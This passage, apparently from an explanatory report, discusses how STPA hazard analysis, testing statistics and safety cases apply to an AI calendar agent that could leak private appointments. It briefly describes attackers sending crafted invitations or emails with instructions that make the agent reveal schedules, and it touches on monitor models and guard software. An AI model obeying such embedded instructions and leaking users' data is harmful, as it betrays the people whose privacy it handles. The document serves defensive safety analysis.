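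The STPA can make the tests more informative by identifying which failure to test for and when it could occur. UCA-2 is most likely when a private appointment displaces a meeting. Suppose this accounts for 2% of emails, or 200 a day. If the testers run all 300 tests on such cases and find no leaks, the 1% bound applies to those 200 emails and allows two leaks a day among them, instead of 100 across all emails. The testers would need a separate sample for the other emails, which can also leak, for example when a user types "moved because of my clinic visit" into the meeting's own description.

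The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby list what this takes:

- the test environment matches the real one;
- the cases come at random from an accurate picture of how people use the system;
- somebody judges every result correctly;
- nothing changes over time, for example through software updates, stored data or new exposure to attack.

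They add that the usual benchmarks for AI do not meet these conditions. If a model writes 300 event titles from ten templates, the result may provide little more evidence than ten tests. If the judge misses one leak in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. It could be much higher if the judge always misses the same kind of leak, such as a hint that never names the illness.

Attackers break the assumptions because they do not choose inputs at random. Only one invitation in ten million may make the agent reveal a schedule. Random tests would almost never include that invitation, but an attacker who finds it can send it to every user. The number of leaks then depends on how hard attackers try, so a rate measured in normal use cannot predict it.

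Ordinary changes in use matter too. If an employer introduces free health checks, the share of emails that involve a private appointment might rise from 2% to 6%. The maximum number of leaks consistent with the test results would then triple, even though the agent is no worse.

Testing provides stronger evidence about a component when there are already good reasons to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical result that if assessors are 95% confident from studying the design that a component has no faults, and it then passes a period of testing without failures, it is likely to run without failures for about ten times as long. Careful review might justify that confidence in the small program that hides unrelated events, but not in the language model. Testing without failures can then support a gradual launch, in which each period without failures justifies a larger release. Koopman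 objects that the first users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and answer that the risk must be tolerable from the first day.

### When the model, prompt, tools or users change

A gradual launch relies on the system staying the same, but the company may replace its language model several times a year. Some parts of the STPA are more likely than others to remain valid after such a change.

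| What changes | What usually survives | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Losses, hazards, control structure and UCAs | All tests of the agent's behaviour, and the loss scenarios that explain it |
| The prompt | The same, unless the agent gets a new responsibility | The same tests, and scenarios about misunderstood instructions |
| The tools | Losses and most hazards | The control structure, the UCAs and their contexts, the rules on where data may go, and the tests |
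| The users | Most of the control structure | The stakeholders and losses, then whatever depends on them, and the choice of test cases |

The UCAs still apply after a change of model because STPA is a worst-case method. UCA-2 is on the list because a revealing email does harm, however rarely the agent writes one. If the list had included only the old model's usual mistakes, the company would have to redo it. The 300 clean tests, however, provide little evidence about the new model. Rerunning them takes little effort for software, and the company should also do so on a schedule if its supplier can change the model without notice.

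A new tool affects more of the analysis. If the company lets the agent read replies to its emails, the agent can receive Bob's message that he cannot come at three, which closes a gap in the control structure. But the agent also reads text from anyone who writes to the user, so every existing UCA must be reviewed again in the context "when an email contains instructions".

New users can make it necessary to redo the analysis from the first step. If a hospital adopts the agent, event titles will name patients, who were not among the stakeholders in the original analysis. The safety case's top claim covered one company's staff, so it does not apply to the hospital.

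The Handbook says that links between the results minimize repeated work. Mylius makes the same point about safety cases, where the links show which claims to revise after a change or an incident. But the links cover only what the analysts had already written down. A hazard that the new tool creates has no links yet, so someone has to ask the four questions again.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Leveson warns that systems drift towards higher risk as people use them differently, and recommends tracking the analysis's assumptions during operation. For the calendar agent, the company could track the share of emails that involve private events and how quickly users approve drafts. Someone also needs to be responsible for each assumption, because a rule that requires re-analysis may not be followed. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*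 lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the problems of dangerous industries.

### How much weight the analysis deserves

STPA is an odd foundation for a safety case because its creator, Leveson, is one of the best-known critics of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the main objection as confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

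In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. STPA offers some protection because analysts look for ways losses could happen rather than reasons they won't. That protection weakens when someone turns the findings into reassuring claims, as in the calendar table above, where every row turns a way to cause harm into a statement that the harm is under control.

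Bloomfield and Rushby want people to challenge those statements. So do Kroll and colleagues, but they warn that appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect if the others see the dissent as part of the procedure. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

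Bloomfield and Rushby value hazard analysis but do not think it can support much of the safety argument. Under what they call the dependability perspective, assurance requires near-complete understanding of a system's critical parts, which nobody has for a language model. The safety case should therefore rely on simpler software that guards the model, and not on the model behaving well. On this view, an STPA identifies what the guards must prevent, and separate evidence must show that they prevent it. That evidence is also limited, because a formal guarantee covers only the rules somebody wrote.

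They also doubt that existing hazard analysis methods are sufficient for AI. They think finding the hazards is feasible for a system with a specific job, like the calendar agent, but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Their first research priority is new methods that cover the new kinds of harm and the way AI becomes embedded in people's lives. They mention, though, that Jatho and colleagues used STPA on a system that monitors prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social hazards in both.

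Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree with the objection that this standard is too high for most products. They accept that many uses of AI need only modest confidence, which valid statistical testing might provide. Models have become much more reliable since 2025, but that answers only part of their concern, because a model can be reliable without anyone understanding it. Mylius cites Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases at all, but argues that the loss scenarios would still give companies a better basis for assessing risk than unstructured discussion would.

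Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, are more favourable to STPA's accident model, STAMP, because it covers managers, regulators and the interactions between parts. However, an analysis is valid only within its frame, and they argue that a more detailed frame makes people more likely to mistake passing the analysis for safety. A safety case with 250 loss scenarios looks thorough, and its length may discourage readers from asking who was left out of the control structure.

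It is unclear whether STAMP will prove as useful for AI, which learns its behaviour from examples, as for systems that follow a written design. Translating social and ethical harms into engineering terms may also lose something important. For example, a table can record that patients value privacy, but it conveys little of what losing it would mean to them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised another objection, that accidents are normal in complex systems and extra safeguards can make those systems even more complex. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson's reply that added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it, and that a redesign that removes the hazard reduces both risk and complexity. For the calendar agent, a checker, a confirmation screen and a second model to watch the first are three more things that can go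 wrong. Hiding unrelated events also adds software, but it leaves less for the other safeguards to catch.

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns of a mistake that is possible with any method that ends in a document, though careful wording can reduce the risk. The claim "The agent passed its STPA" makes the mistake more likely. A better claim states its scope: "On 1 December, the agent controlled the 12 UCAs that we identified, for one company's staff, with this model and these three tools."

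### Use by developers, regulators and standards

The most direct evidence on frontier developers is Mylius's September 2025 review of safety frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In these frameworks, the companies set out which capabilities would trigger which protections. They mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but none describes a systematic method such as STPA, even though Google's reliability engineers had already reported good results from it in 2021. Companies revise these documents often and may do more in private than they publish.

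Outsiders did the published STPA work on frontier systems, using public documents. Mylius recommends that developers state in their frameworks how they look for hazards, and that those without a structured method try STPA on a single threat. One or two people could do this, after a few weeks of training if they already work in system safety. They should record the hours they spend and the new scenarios they find, so the company can judge whether to continue.

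Kroll and colleagues describe the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST as the focal point for industry and government. The framework is voluntary and by design does not prescribe how to do the work, so each organisation has to choose its own method of hazard analysis. They find that the emerging technical standards deal mostly with the behaviour or reliability of single components and do not cover interactions across the system, which are STPA's main subject. A regulator who wanted to require STPA would not have to write the rules for it, because SAE's J3307 already sets out what a proper analysis contains. The regulator would still have to decide which losses the analysis must cover, because J3307 cannot determine them.
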